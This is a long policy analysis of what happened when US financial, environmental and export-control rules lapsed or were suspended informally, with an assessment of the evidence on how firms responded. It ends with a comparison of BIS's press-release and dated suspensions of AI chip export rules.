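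### What the lending data can and cannot separate

The leveraged loan market as a whole became riskier in 2018. By November the share of large new loans going to companies with debt above six times earnings had passed its 2007 and 2014 peaks, according to the Federal Reserve report quoted in The Trusted Professional's *Federal Reserve Identifies Growing Risks to Economic Stability*. The stock of leveraged loans grew by 20.1% that year, compared with an average of 15.8% a year since 1997, and reached $1.15 trillion, according to Axios' *The Fed is sounding the alarm on leveraged loans* (2019). But both figures include nonbanks, which the guidance had never restrained, and growth was only about four points above average. Investors were also eager to buy these loans, which would have pushed lenders towards looser terms whatever the rules were.

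Banks' own reports to their regulators have a different flaw, because changes in the totals across 2017 reflect how banks classified loans as well as how much they lent. In the regulators' 2017 review, banks' leveraged loan commitments rose by $792 billion in one year, to $1.76 trillion. The lenders' trade group LSTA pointed out that this was mainly because banks had changed their definitions of a leveraged loan to satisfy the regulators.

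Enforcement records don't show whether banks changed their behavior either. The regulators said in October 2020 that they had taken no enforcement action specific to leveraged lending against large or mid-sized banks in the previous five years, according to GAO's *Agencies Have Not Found Leveraged Lending to Significantly Threaten Stability* (2020). The guidance plainly operated for about two of those years and not for the other three, and the number of cases was zero in both periods. In September 2018 the regulators also said that they do not take enforcement actions based on guidance. GAO did not assess whether that statement changed how examiners worked.

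Abuzov and colleagues offer the most direct statistical evidence on the lapse. They report results consistent with their main effects reverting after the guidance lapsed, with bank customers' borrowing moving back towards its earlier pattern. The paper is less reliable on timing. It dates GAO's decision to 2018, a year late, and elsewhere places the lapse after the 2016 election. Its main sample ends in mid-2018, about three quarters after the decision, and its main estimates count those quarters as part of the period when the guidance applied. If banks had already begun to revert, the estimates somewhat understate the guidance's effect while examiners were using it.

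This evidence does not isolate the effect of the gap, because the only period of real doubt ran from October 2017 to late February 2018, and the speeches that ended it also loosened the policy. Still, the sequence of events suggests that banks followed their examiners throughout. They largely ignored the guidance when it was new and nobody was pressing them, complied after the 2014 letters, and loosened openly once the agency heads had spoken. GAO's decision seems to have mattered mostly because it gave those officials a reason to speak. A study could test this by treating the four months separately and comparing banks with nonbanks within them.

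The OCC (2025) and the FDIC formally rescinded the guidance on 5 December 2025, more than eight years after GAO's decision. They said it had been too restrictive, had pushed lending to nonbanks, and had never gone to Congress. In its place they listed eight general principles and told each bank to write its own definition of a leveraged loan. The Federal Reserve had not yet acted, according to White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*, so the regulators no longer had a common position.

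Banks gained ground after the repeal, but the repeal is only one possible cause. In the first quarter of 2026, bank lending to companies rose by 12.7% while private credit firms' lending volume fell by 14%, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Win More Business as Private Debt Shrinks* (2026). The article credits a wave of deregulation, but also fears of loan losses, which had made funding more expensive for private lenders. Its bank figure covers lending to companies generally, not just leveraged loans. In the syndicated loan market, White & Case's *Selectivity shapes loan issuance in cautious market* found that refinancing and similar deals with existing borrowers made up 73% of US activity in the first half of 2026, which looks more like caution than renewed risk-taking. However, buyout loans reached $37.6 billion in the second quarter, the highest quarterly total since 2022. Winston & Strawn's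 *OCC and FDIC rescind interagency leveraged lending guidance* had warned that capital requirements and investors' appetite might continue to limit banks regardless of the guidance.

### Retirement advice

In April 2016 the Labor Department issued a rule that made most brokers who advise on retirement savings *fiduciaries*, who must put the client's interest first. Part of it applied from June 2017, and the department had postponed the rest by the time the Fifth Circuit vacated the whole rule on 15 March 2018.

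The ruling caused trouble for firms that had complied with the rule. An exemption issued with the rule had let fiduciaries take commissions if they met certain standards of conduct, and some firms had rebuilt their systems around it. Without the exemption, the same commissions might have broken older law. In May 2018 the Labor Department announced that it would not pursue firms working "diligently and in good faith" to meet those standards. Unlike the BIS non-enforcement policy for AI chips, which gave relief to companies that ignored a rule, this policy gave relief to companies that kept following one no longer in force. A new exemption took effect in February 2021, almost three years after the ruling.

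The best-known study of the rule, *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* by Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang, examines variable annuities, which are retirement investments that insurers sell largely through brokers. It estimated that sales were about five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. After the department proposed the rule, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%, and insurers made cheaper products relatively more available. Much of the rule never applied, so a large part of this response came from firms expecting a duty.

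That estimate covers the rule's effect when it arrived, but does not show how much of the change lasted after the rule lapsed. Insurers had a reason to keep selling the cheaper annuities because they had already paid to develop them, but brokers' old incentives had also returned. Merrill Lynch, a large firm, partly reverted. It had stopped offering new commission-based retirement accounts because of the rule, and in August 2018 it announced that it would allow them again.

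Other firms had good reason to keep their new procedures. In April 2018, a month after the ruling, the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed its own best-interest standard for brokers, which became compulsory in June 2020. A firm that kept its compliance system in 2019 may have valued it, wanted the protection the Labor Department had promised, or been waiting for the next rule, and outsiders could not tell which. Sales data cannot isolate the effect of the gap, because both the promised protection and the coming standard gave firms reason to keep their procedures.

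### Dealer markups on car loans

When a car dealer arranges a loan, the lender quotes a rate and often lets the dealer add to it and keep part of the difference. If the lender quotes 5% and the dealer writes 7% on a five-year loan of $25,000, the buyer pays about $1,400 more. In March 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders in a bulletin that they could be liable under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if this discretion led to minority borrowers paying more. Ally agreed to pay $98 million that December to settle a case brought by the Bureau, and later settlements with Honda, Fifth Third and Toyota limited markups to 1.25 percentage points on loans of up to five years and one point on longer ones.

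GAO decided in December 2017 that the bulletin was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Congress disapproved it, and the president signed the resolution on 21 May 2018, so the doubt about the bulletin itself lasted less than six months. The statute against lending discrimination stayed in force, as it did when the Bureau withdrew its AI circulars in 2025.

Alexander Butler, Erik Mayer and James Weston, in *Racial Disparities in the Auto Loan Market*, matched credit records with mortgage records, which include the borrower's race. Black and Hispanic borrowers paid interest rates about 0.7 percentage points higher than comparable white borrowers. The Bureau's enforcement policy, which they date from 2013 to 2018, reduced the unexplained gap by nearly 60%. This is strong evidence that lenders and dealers responded to the policy. But the sample includes only people who appear in mortgage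 records, who are probably better off than the average car buyer. The researchers observed interest rates but not dealers' markups. Their estimate compares borrowers before and during enforcement, so it does not measure whether the gap widened again afterwards.

Continued compliance is easier to establish for the lenders that had settled. The vote in Congress did not cancel their legally binding orders, so they had to keep their markup limits for as long as the orders lasted. Other lenders could raise their limits at once. Comparing the two groups after May 2018 would be a fair way to check whether lenders went back to their earlier practices, but it would measure the effect of a looser policy. The bulletin was clearly gone by then, though lenders could still be unsure how a court would apply the statute to markups.

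### Overdraft income at credit unions

The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) regulates credit unions, which are lenders owned by their members. From the first quarter of 2024, it required those with more than $1 billion in assets to include their income from overdraft and bounced-payment fees in the quarterly reports that NCUA publishes for each credit union. On 3 March 2025, its chairman, Kyle Hauptman, announced that this would stop, starting with the reports for the end of that month. Examiners would collect the figures instead, and the public would see only totals. Two other board members objected in separate statements nine days later, according to Reg Report's *Unilateral decision on blocking credit union reporting of overdraft fees creates rift* (2025).

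NCUA argued that it had only changed a form. It had sent the change to the White House as "non-substantive" under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which let it skip public comment. GAO answered in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Withdrawal of Fee Reporting Requirements* (2026) that an action can fall under both laws. NCUA Chairman Hauptman had said that publishing each credit union's fees discouraged it from serving low-income communities. GAO inferred that the withdrawal was meant to encourage credit unions to charge such fees where appropriate, which affects the people who pay them.

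NCUA had not sent the withdrawal to Congress, so in GAO's view the reporting duty arguably never ended. But credit unions could hardly keep complying, since NCUA no longer collected the figures in the quarterly reports. At most, they could publish the numbers voluntarily. Their failure to report is therefore not evidence of what they preferred, unlike a bank's choice to arrange a loan above the old limit.

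The withdrawal removed most of the evidence that could show whether credit unions raised their fees once nobody could compare them. The public record for individual credit unions covers only the four quarters of 2024. There are no earlier figures to show whether publication had lowered fees, and smaller credit unions cannot serve as a comparison group because they never had to report. National totals would not settle this, since they could rise because members overdraw more often or because one large credit union changes its prices. Examiners will have figures for individual credit unions, but NCUA treats examination reports as exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

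A joint resolution introduced in the U.S. Congress after GAO's decision would nullify the withdrawal. If it became law, NCUA would presumably have to restore the public reports, but the series would still have a gap beginning in March 2025, the period a researcher would need.

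## How did companies behave when environmental rules lapsed?

US environmental agencies dropped or suspended several rules by memo or notice between 2017 and 2020. The record of how companies responded differs from the loan data, because air monitors kept measuring pollution whatever the rules required and plants' permits are mostly public. But only the 2020 pandemic enforcement memo has led to a national study comparing places where a lapse should have mattered a lot with places where it should have mattered less. Evidence on the other episodes comes from an agency's review of its own files, internal documents that journalists obtained, and companies' notices to customers.

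| What lapsed | How it lapsed | How that ended |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on glider trucks | EPA memo, 6 July 2018 | EPA withdrew the memo, 26 July 2018 |
| Limits on some refrigerant gases | EPA notice, 27 April 2018 | Court vacated the notice, 7 April 2020 |
| Penalties for killing birds by accident | Interior Department legal opinion, 22 December 2017 | Court vacated the opinion, 11 August 2020 |
| Penalties for missed pollution tests and reports | EPA memo, 26 March 2020 | The policy expired, 31 August 2020 |
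| Permanent strict standards for large emitters of toxic air pollutants | EPA memo, 25 January 2018 | EPA wrote the change into a rule, November 2020 |
| Federal protection of some streams and wetlands | Formal rule, in effect from 22 June 2020 | Court vacated the rule, 30 August 2021 |

The wetlands rule differs from the other cases because two agencies made it properly, after taking comments. It is still a useful comparison because developers had good reason to think it would not last.

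### Twenty days for glider trucks

A glider truck is a new truck body with a diesel engine that predates the current emission limits. It costs less than an ordinary new truck. According to the American Thoracic Society (2018), a medical association for lung specialists, about 10,000 gliders were sold in 2015, and EPA's tests found that they emit up to 55 times as much pollution as trucks that meet the current limits.

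A 2016 rule limited each maker to 300 glider trucks a year from January 2018. EPA proposed repealing the restrictions in November 2017 but had not finished the repeal when its head, Scott Pruitt, resigned the following July. The day after he announced his departure, EPA promised not to enforce the cap against small makers in 2018 and 2019 if they stayed within the looser 2017 limit, according to Land Line's *EPA won’t enforce glider cap through 2019*.

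Fitzgerald Glider Kits (2018), the leading maker, welcomed the promise three days later and announced that assemblers could now operate while EPA completed the repeal. But the Sierra Club and two other groups sued on 10 July, and the D.C. Circuit suspended the promise on 18 July. Pruitt's successor, Andrew Wheeler, withdrew it on 26 July.

The American Thoracic Society had expected sales to return to their 2015 level. No public count exists of the trucks makers built in reliance on the promise, but the number was probably small because the court intervened after twelve days. The cap was also annual, so any truck a maker finished in early July still counted towards its 300 after the promise ended.

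The truck and engine makers Volvo, Cummins and Navistar told EPA in 2017 that they opposed repealing the cap, because gliders competed with trucks and engines that they had spent heavily to bring within the limits. Chip exporters faced no similar lobbying from rivals and no lawsuit.

### Refrigerants: a divided industry and a patchwork of states

EPA (2018) suspended the agency's limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which cool supermarket freezers and air conditioners, calling this a "near-term" step. The notice stayed in effect for almost two years, until the D.C. Circuit vacated it in *Wheeler*.

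Suppliers told customers about the change, sometimes inaccurately. In June 2018, National Refrigerants' *2018 SNAP Rule 20 Regulatory Update* (2018), a bulletin for food retailers, correctly explained that EPA would not enforce the 2015 restrictions until it had worked out how to carry out the *Mexichem* ruling, which had struck down part of them. But the bulletin also said the court had ruled that EPA could neither require companies to replace HFCs nor "restrict their use". The court had left the ban on new switches to HFCs in place. A supermarket chain that relied on the bulletin would have thought all the limits were illegal, when EPA had only stopped enforcing the ones that survived the ruling.

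Other suppliers said less. Hussmann, which makes display refrigerators for shops, told customers after a second court ruling in April 2019 that EPA had not yet decided how to revise the programme. Customers choosing equipment that would run for fifteen years learned only that the rules might change.

No public count exists of the companies that took up HFCs because of the notice, or that cancelled plans to give them up. The chemical makers' behavior is easier to see because they went to court. Mexichem and Arkema, which sold HFCs, had challenged the limits, and they later joined a second case to defend EPA's notice. Honeywell and Chemours, which had developed replacements for HFCs, defended the 2015 limits and unsuccessfully asked the Supreme Court to restore them. EPA defended its limits in the first case but sided with the HFC makers in the second, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *The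 Latest on HFCs*.

California then wrote EPA's limits into state law in September 2018, Washington and Vermont passed similar laws in 2019, and New Jersey followed in January 2020. As a result, manufacturers could sell some freezers in Texas that were illegal in California, even though the federal text was the same in both states.

In December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which orders EPA to cut the production and import of HFCs by 85% by 2036. Honeywell, Chemours and the main trade group for makers of cooling equipment supported it. The patchwork of state laws gave manufacturers a reason to want a single national rule, but they probably had others. Many other countries had already agreed to phase HFCs down, and the law hands out production and import rights that have a market value once the gas becomes scarce. Part of an industry may work to end a regulatory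 gap, as happened here, though a company that has already invested in replacing the old technology has far more reason to do so than one that has not.

### Bird deaths

The Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918 makes it a crime to kill most wild birds without permission. Since the 1970s the government had used the Act against companies that killed birds by accident, and BP agreed to pay $100 million under it after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In December 2017 the Interior Department concluded in a legal opinion, *The Migratory Bird Treaty Act Does Not Prohibit Incidental Take* (2017), that the Act does not cover deaths that result from an activity but are not its purpose. This reversed an opinion the department had issued eleven months earlier. National Geographic (2020) reported that conservationists feared businesses would have little incentive to limit such deaths.

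The best evidence on what followed comes from emails and memos that The New York Times obtained in 2019 and reported in an article excerpted by the research blog beSpacific. Oil spills, construction crews and chemical contamination killed birds and destroyed nests, and the federal government did not respond. The newspaper counted nearly two dozen incidents across 15 states in which officers discussed whether to act, and found that officials sometimes discouraged simple precautions such as reporting dead birds.

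In Virginia, a plan to expand a bridge and tunnel threatened the nesting ground of about 25,000 seabirds. State engineers had considered building an artificial island for the birds, but they dropped the idea in 2018 after federal officials advised them that such measures were now voluntary. In February 2020, following the press coverage, the state announced that it would create new nesting habitat after all. Public attention led to protection for the birds after the threat of prosecution was gone, at least for a large project run by a state government. It is unlikely to lead a company to protect birds from a waste pit on a remote oilfield.

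Electricity companies appear to have kept more of their precautions. Power Magazine's *Power Companies Advance Voluntary Avian Protection Without Threat of Liability* reported that they were continuing voluntary programmes to protect birds. This makes commercial sense because a large bird that touches two wires can cut off customers' power, and separate laws still protect eagles and endangered species. A net over a pit of oily waste water costs money to maintain and benefits only the birds. If companies followed their incentives, they kept the precautions that paid for themselves and dropped others. Neither the Times documents nor the trade press gives the numbers needed to check this.

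The documents are good evidence of how officials behaved but much weaker evidence of how companies did. No one seems to have counted how many nets or warning lights companies removed. Official records of bird deaths don't reliably show how companies behaved either, because companies had less reason to report dead birds after 2017. A fall in reports could mean fewer deaths or less reporting.

A company that matched its precautions to federal policy would have had to change them repeatedly. A court in New York vacated the opinion in August 2020. Interior wrote the same position into a regulation that took effect in March 2021, revoked it that December, and reinstated the original opinion in April 2025. A wind farm that opened in 2017 has operated through five reversals. For equipment that lasts decades, keeping inexpensive precautions in place is probably cheaper than removing and reinstalling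 them as the policy changes.

### Missed tests and reports during the pandemic

In March 2020 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade group, asked President Trump to excuse its members from routine pollution testing and reporting. Six days later, the EPA announced that it did not expect to seek penalties for missed monitoring, sampling or reporting if it agreed that COVID-19 was the cause. Companies had to keep supporting documents and show them on request.

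The policy had no end date at first. Democratic lawmakers, several states and EPA's inspector general criticized it, and in June EPA set it to expire on 31 August (Wilner, 2020). EPA had backdated the policy to 13 March, so it covered 172 days.

EPA maintained that the memo changed only procedures, and researchers at AEI, a think tank, likewise noted that it left the emission standards alone. That is broadly right, but Kowalski reports in *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases* that the memo also suggested EPA might not seek civil penalties from companies that exceeded their permit limits because of the pandemic.

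Few companies formally invoked the memo. Nost, Breseman and colleagues analysed EPA's public compliance database in *More Permission to Pollute*, written for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a network of academics and nonprofits. In March and April 2020, only 325 facilities told EPA that COVID-19 had prevented them from submitting their water pollution reports. About 16,550 others filed late or not at all, together missing more than 350,000 reports.

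The second number, the 2020 total, was the fourth highest in 20 years, and one of the previous three springs had been worse. Many facilities evidently miss these deadlines in normal times, so the analysis is stronger evidence that EPA tolerated late reporting all along than that the memo caused a surge.

The drop in smokestack tests is harder to dismiss. Companies carried out about 2,000 fewer than in the same two months of 2019, a fall of 40%. Tests had been declining since 2016, but much more slowly. EPA pointed out that closed plants cannot test their smokestacks. Nost and colleagues replied that reporting of environmental data, though not specifically of these tests, had also fallen in parts of Oklahoma and Texas that had not shut down. Closures probably explain only part of the drop, but the database does not show how much.

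Reported violations fell as well, with about 20% fewer breaches of water permits than in 2019. This is weak evidence that pollution fell, because regulators learn of most violations from the companies' own measurements, and a plant that stops measuring also stops reporting violations. SkyTruth's *EPA’s temporary suspension of environmental enforcement seems to have reduced pollution reporting* (2022) also found fewer reports of pollution incidents, but suggested only that the drop might be linked to the memo.

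The Associated Press asked all 50 states for records and found more than 3,000 cases in which regulators had waived requirements because of the pandemic. States had replaced the missing federal rule in the refrigerant case, but many relaxed their own rules during the pandemic. Nine states did sue EPA over its memo.

Almost all the applicants said they wanted to protect workers and the public, and a handful admitted they were trying to cut costs. On the day EPA announced its policy, Marathon Petroleum asked Indiana for relief from leak detection, groundwater sampling and emissions testing. A spokesman later said that the company had sought broad relief while it was unclear how long lockdowns would last, and that it had continued monitoring emissions and usually met its deadlines. ONEOK, an energy company, skipped groundwater sampling at a North Dakota site where at least 837,000 gallons of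 natural gas liquids had leaked since 2015. It resumed sampling in June, well before the policy expired.

These companies had asked first, so each left a document that a regulator or journalist could check. The thousands that filed nothing left no explanation. A company that followed the procedure and used the memo openly was therefore more exposed to criticism than one that ignored its deadlines.

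### Did pollution rise?

Persico and Johnson (2020), in *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic*, studied air pollution in 2,106 counties. They grouped the counties using the Toxics Release Inventory, an EPA list of sites that must report releases of toxic chemicals. The first group was the 650 counties with at least six such sites, and the second was the 1,456 counties with one to five. If the memo encouraged industry to pollute more, pollution should have risen more in the first group than in the second after 26 March.

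This method is called difference in differences. Suppose that fine-particle pollution rose from 7.0 to 7.9 micrograms per cubic metre in counties with many sites and from 7.0 to 7.1 in counties with few. The estimated effect is the first increase minus the second, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Subtracting the second increase accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as those caused by the weather.

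Persico and Johnson estimated the effect at 0.82 micrograms, or about 12%, using daily data from 24 February to 25 April 2020. That is about a fifteenth of the national limit for average annual exposure at the time, which was 12 micrograms. The study controlled for stay-at-home orders and for how far people travelled, as measured by their phones.

The pollution estimate changed little between versions. It was 13% in the version that Reilly (2020), in *Study of emissions and virus deaths implicates EPA policy*, reported in July 2020, 14% in September, and 11.8% in the published article by Persico and Johnson (2021), *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*. The estimated health effects changed much more. Between July 2020 and publication, the estimated increase in COVID-19 deaths fell from 19% to 10.6%, while the estimated increase in cases rose from 39% to 53%. The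 health estimates depend on further assumptions about how the virus spreads, so they are less useful for judging how companies responded.

### Objections to the pollution estimate

EPA told Grist that the research offered "no support" for the claim that its policy had increased pollution. Wheeler argued that the policy did not allow any increase in emissions, but he had not read the study when Kowalski asked him about it. His argument about what the policy permitted does not address what companies did, which the study tried to measure.

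A journal rejected the first version of the article over a more serious problem. Its reviewers pointed out that plants might have polluted more because workers were ill, not because EPA had relaxed enforcement. Persico then excluded every county that had reported COVID-19 cases before 26 March, and found a similar increase in pollution. This deals with illness fairly well, but not with other effects of the pandemic that reached places without cases, such as missing spare parts or contractors who could not travel, which was ONEOK's explanation.

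The counties with many sites were also much more populous, averaging about 359,000 people compared with 47,000 in the other group, and almost five times as densely populated. Lockdowns probably changed traffic, construction and home heating differently in the two groups. Persico and Johnson checked whether this affected their estimates of deaths and cases by limiting the comparison to denser counties, and those results held.

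The May 2020 version also has a technical weakness. The equation for pollution, as printed, adjusts for each county's usual level and for the day of the week, but not for changes that all counties shared after 26 March, so a nationwide rise could have been included in the estimate. The paper's strongest defence is that the same comparison for March 2017, 2018 and 2019 showed no major difference between the groups, which makes an ordinary seasonal pattern an unlikely explanation.

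The study used counts of industrial sites and measurements of the air around them, not data on individual companies, so it cannot show whether the sites that skipped tests were the ones that polluted more. Persico did find that counties where pollution rose had more facilities that EPA had already classed as "high priority violators". She suggested two ways the memo could have increased emissions. Polluting might be cheaper without penalties, and a company that stops measuring may take longer to notice a fault. A manager who believed the official account that the memo only affected paperwork could easily have let the second happen without deciding to break the law.

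Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability*, reached a similar conclusion from much thinner evidence. They compared Contra Costa County in California, which has four oil refineries, with Sacramento County, which has none, and also paired two counties with different amounts of manufacturing. Particle levels in Contra Costa stayed close to their 2009 to 2019 average, although the lockdown had cut traffic. They also cite work showing that particle levels in Los Angeles barely changed either, while another pollutant fell, so flat levels in one county are weak evidence of what its refineries were doing.

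Taken together, the studies make it likely that particle pollution rose somewhat more in industrial counties after late March 2020. It is much less certain that the memo caused the rise, because it took effect nationwide in the same weeks as most of the lockdowns.

### Plants that left the strict category

In January 2018, an EPA memo ended the "once in, always in" policy. This let a major source of toxic air pollutants become an "area source", with lighter duties, if it accepted enforceable limits below the major-source thresholds. Unlike the pandemic waivers, which expired, the new permits that plants received this way lasted.

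Critics objected because reclassified plants could legally pollute more. For example, a furniture factory that would emit 40 tons of a solvent a year without controls would emit 2 tons if the strict standard required it to capture 95%. If it reclassified and accepted a limit just below the 10-ton threshold for a single pollutant, it could legally emit almost five times as much. Legal Planet (2018), a law school blog, warned that the change could more than double toxic air pollution in California, though the underlying analysis assumed the worst case throughout.

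Two years later, EPA had found far fewer reclassifications than such projections implied. *Review of Reclassification Actions*, an EPA memorandum (Torres, 2020), covers 69 plants that had reclassified or were doing so. EPA had heard of 34 by March 2019 and another 35 by February 2020. Forty-five of the 69 applied coatings, such as makers of furniture, boats and printed films. Commenters had accused EPA of "cherry picking" the first 34, and Torres replied that these were the only ones the agency had known about. EPA relied on state permitting authorities to report such changes, so it may have missed some.

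Torres concluded, for plausible reasons, that most of the plants would keep controlling pollution as they had before. Of the 21 coating plants in the first group, 20 had met the strict standard by switching to paints and resins with little or no toxic content, which their new permits still required. Going back would have meant paying to change the production process again and paying more for waste disposal. Emissions from before the memo support Torres's conclusion. EPA had 2017 figures for 23 of the first 34 plants, and all 23 were already below the thresholds.

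But 2017 was the year before the memo, so those figures cannot show what the plants did after reclassifying. Torres mainly checked whether the new permit named the same method of control as the old rules. If it did, EPA "assumed no potential for emissions increases". That was a prediction from documents, and nobody in the review measured emissions afterwards. Torres also credited three power and heating plants with cutting emissions in order to reclassify, but the cuts were already in the 2017 data, before the memo gave them that option.

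Some of the plants did get lighter monitoring. A Citgo fuel terminal in Florida burns off petrol vapour when it loads trucks. Its new permit no longer required continuous monitoring of the burner's temperature, only a check that the pilot flame was lit and a yearly test of the burner. Torres argued that monitoring requirements "do not change emissions", but in the next sentence explained that they help operators prevent increases. The second statement is more convincing and is close to what Persico suggested about the pandemic memo. EPA also conceded that some of the permits would have been stronger with a wider safety margin and clearer instructions for checking compliance.

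Few plants applied, perhaps because most had less to gain than critics thought. A plant that has already paid for cleaner paint saves little except paperwork. Some may also have waited to see whether the policy would survive. Because plants needed a new permit, they responded more slowly than an exporter could, but the permits also gave the public a record of each plant that changed status, which the chip press release did not.

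### Wetlands and approvals that outlast a rule

Filling a protected wetland normally requires a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. In June 2020, a new definition of "waters of the United States" removed many streams and wetlands from federal protection. Developers who owned them could then fill them without a federal permit, unless another law applied.

Builders could also protect themselves against a change of policy by asking the Corps for an *approved jurisdictional determination*, a written decision on whether a site contains protected waters. These decisions are normally valid for five years, so a landowner who obtained one in 2020 could expect to rely on it until 2025, even if the next administration restored the old definition.

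The Corps reviewed 55,519 waters and other features under the new definition and found more than 40,000 of them unprotected, according to E&E News figures reproduced by PEER, an association of public employees. In June 2021, EPA and the Army announced that they knew of 333 projects that would previously have needed a permit to fill wetlands or streams and no longer did. They also said that almost none of the more than 1,500 streams assessed in Arizona and New Mexico had qualified for protection.

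Neither figure measures how much land developers filled because of the rule. The 40,000 features include ditches and other minor waters that earlier definitions might also have excluded, and many owners may have asked for a decision without building anything. The count of 333 projects comes closer, but some of them may never have gone ahead. The true number could also be higher, because developers who no longer needed a permit had no duty to tell anyone, and the agencies could count only the projects they had heard about.

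Restoring a filled wetland is slow, expensive, and often only partly successful, so a lapse matters more there than for a smokestack test, which a plant can carry out a month late. Illegal chip exports are similar to filled wetlands because the government can punish the seller years later but has little chance of getting the chips back. In both cases, even a short lapse can do lasting harm, and a company may keep the benefit permanently.

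The case of Twin Pines Minerals, which wanted to mine near the Okefenokee swamp in Georgia, shows how valuable and how reliable these written decisions were. In 2020 the Corps determined that nearly 400 acres of wetlands on the company's site were no longer under federal jurisdiction. A federal court in Arizona vacated the definition in August 2021, and in June 2022 the Army withdrew the decision, saying the Corps should have consulted a tribe with ties to the area. Twin Pines sued, and two months later the government settled and restored the decision. The company still needed state permits, and it never opened the mine. A conservation group bought the land in 2025.

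In January 2022, the Corps said it would not rely on decisions made under the vacated definition when it considered new permits, but that stand-alone decisions would generally remain valid until they expired. This policy favored developers who had moved quickly. It also left builders who needed no permit better off than those whose projects still required some federal approval.

States offered uneven protection in the meantime. California had its own wetlands rules, and Arizona passed a law in 2021 to protect a list of waters that federal law might no longer cover, but other states had few protections of their own. In 2023, in *Sackett v. EPA*, the Supreme Court read the Clean Water Act narrowly, permanently removing federal protection from many of the same wetlands. Many owners who had hurried to obtain a determination in 2020 that their land was exempt would therefore have been exempt after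 the ruling anyway.

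## How can a rule be ended without leaving a gap?

In 2025, BIS suspended two export rules, the AI Diffusion Rule by press release in May and its restrictions on affiliates of listed companies by published rule in November. Only the press release left exporters in doubt, and that doubt lasted more than a year. There are still real arguments for using a press release, which is quicker.

### The case for a press release

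An agency can act quickly by issuing a press release. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) noted that BIS acted two days before companies had to comply. Exporters who would have needed a licence on Thursday learned on Tuesday that BIS would not enforce the requirement.

It also spares companies the cost of preparing for a rule that is about to be rescinded. They would have had to sort customers by country tier, apply for licences and train staff, and then undo most of it. BIS argued in its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by ranking them in a second tier.

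Officials can also announce a suspension before agreeing on what to keep. Agencies that must take public comments need months to complete the formal process, and courts have struck down several attempts to shorten it. Such an agency may have to choose between enforcing a rule it intends to abolish and announcing that it will not enforce that rule.

These arguments are weaker for BIS than for most agencies. BIS could have published a suspension without taking comments, because Congress exempted export controls from that procedure. The new administration had also been in office for almost four months by 13 May. A new government needs time to appoint people and decide what it wants, but by then any company that had prepared for the deadline had already spent most of the money, and an announcement in March would have saved more of it.

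### Objections and replies

The chip rule shows how much doubt a press release can leave about which duties survive. WilmerHale pointed out that guidance BIS issued the same day might itself trigger licence requirements, so exporters had to work out from several informal documents what BIS had relaxed and what it had tightened. A defender of the press release could reply that it was too vague, not too informal, since BIS's guidance of May 2026 was just as informal and settled the question of Chinese-owned buyers in about a page.

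That reply is correct, but the two faults are connected. To publish a suspension, BIS's staff would have had to write an instruction for section 744.23, and would probably have noticed that part of the headquarters licence requirement had moved. A press release can be just as precise, but its author can write it without checking for such changes.

The lack of public comment is a serious objection for most agencies but a minor one here. BIS did not take comments before the published suspension in November 2025 either. It set aside the comments it had received on the affiliates rule for later rulemakings, and it did the same when it extended the suspension a year later.

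Informal suspension also rewards companies that are willing to take risks. A cautious distributor that followed the Code lost sales to one that trusted the press release. The announcement plainly covered sales to Malaysian-owned buyers, and every company could read it, so none had a special advantage in those sales. But in sales to Chinese subsidiaries, companies that read the announcement more aggressively won more business, and Nvidia, by its own account, had a letter from Commerce that ruled those sales out. Nobody can measure this advantage because there is no reliable count of sales to Chinese subsidiaries.

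### Two suspensions by the same agency

BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence to receive US goods. The affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, automatically extended the same restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. Exporters without good ownership data struggled to comply, according to the law firm Fenwick.

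The suspension was part of a trade deal. In exchange, China agreed to suspend the worldwide application of its new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2025).

This suspension also began informally. The Treasury secretary, not BIS, broke the news in a Fox Business interview on 30 October (ArentFox Schiff, 2025), and a White House fact sheet followed on 1 November. But the fact sheet gave a start date of 10 November, and BIS filed its rule with the Federal Register that morning. Exporters therefore knew that the affiliates rule still applied on 9 November and did not apply the next day.

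| | AI Diffusion Rule | Affiliates rule |
|---|---|---|
| First announcement | BIS press release, 13 May 2025 | Television interview, 30 October 2025 |
| Notice in the Federal Register | November 2026, with the repeal | Filed 10 November 2025, printed two days later |
| What BIS suspended | Enforcement of "the AI Diffusion Rule" | Every change the rule had made to five parts of the regulations |
| Text in force meanwhile | The Diffusion Rule's | The text from before the affiliates rule |
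| End date | None | 9 November 2026, later 10 January 2027 |

BIS wrote two sets of instructions into the November 2025 rule. One set removed the affiliates provisions immediately. The other, twelve instructions dated 10 November 2026, restored them, so the restrictions would have returned on that date if BIS had done nothing more.

BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), filed on 5 November and published on 9 November, extended the suspension of the affiliates rule by two months. China extended its own suspension of several trade measures for the same period, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. As of early December 2026, the rule is still suspended.

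BIS was slightly careless about the new end date, writing in the summary that the suspension runs "through" 10 January 2027 but in the binding line on dates that it runs "until" then. In the 2025 suspension, "until November 9" included that day, so the restrictions should return on 11 January unless BIS acts again.

A dated suspension therefore makes the current law clear, since companies can read in the Code which duties apply today, but it does little to clarify what the law will be later. An exporter who had spent the year preparing for 10 November got a few days' notice that the date would not matter yet. Companies that dismantled their ownership checks in 2025 have to decide whether to rebuild them each time the suspension is due to end.

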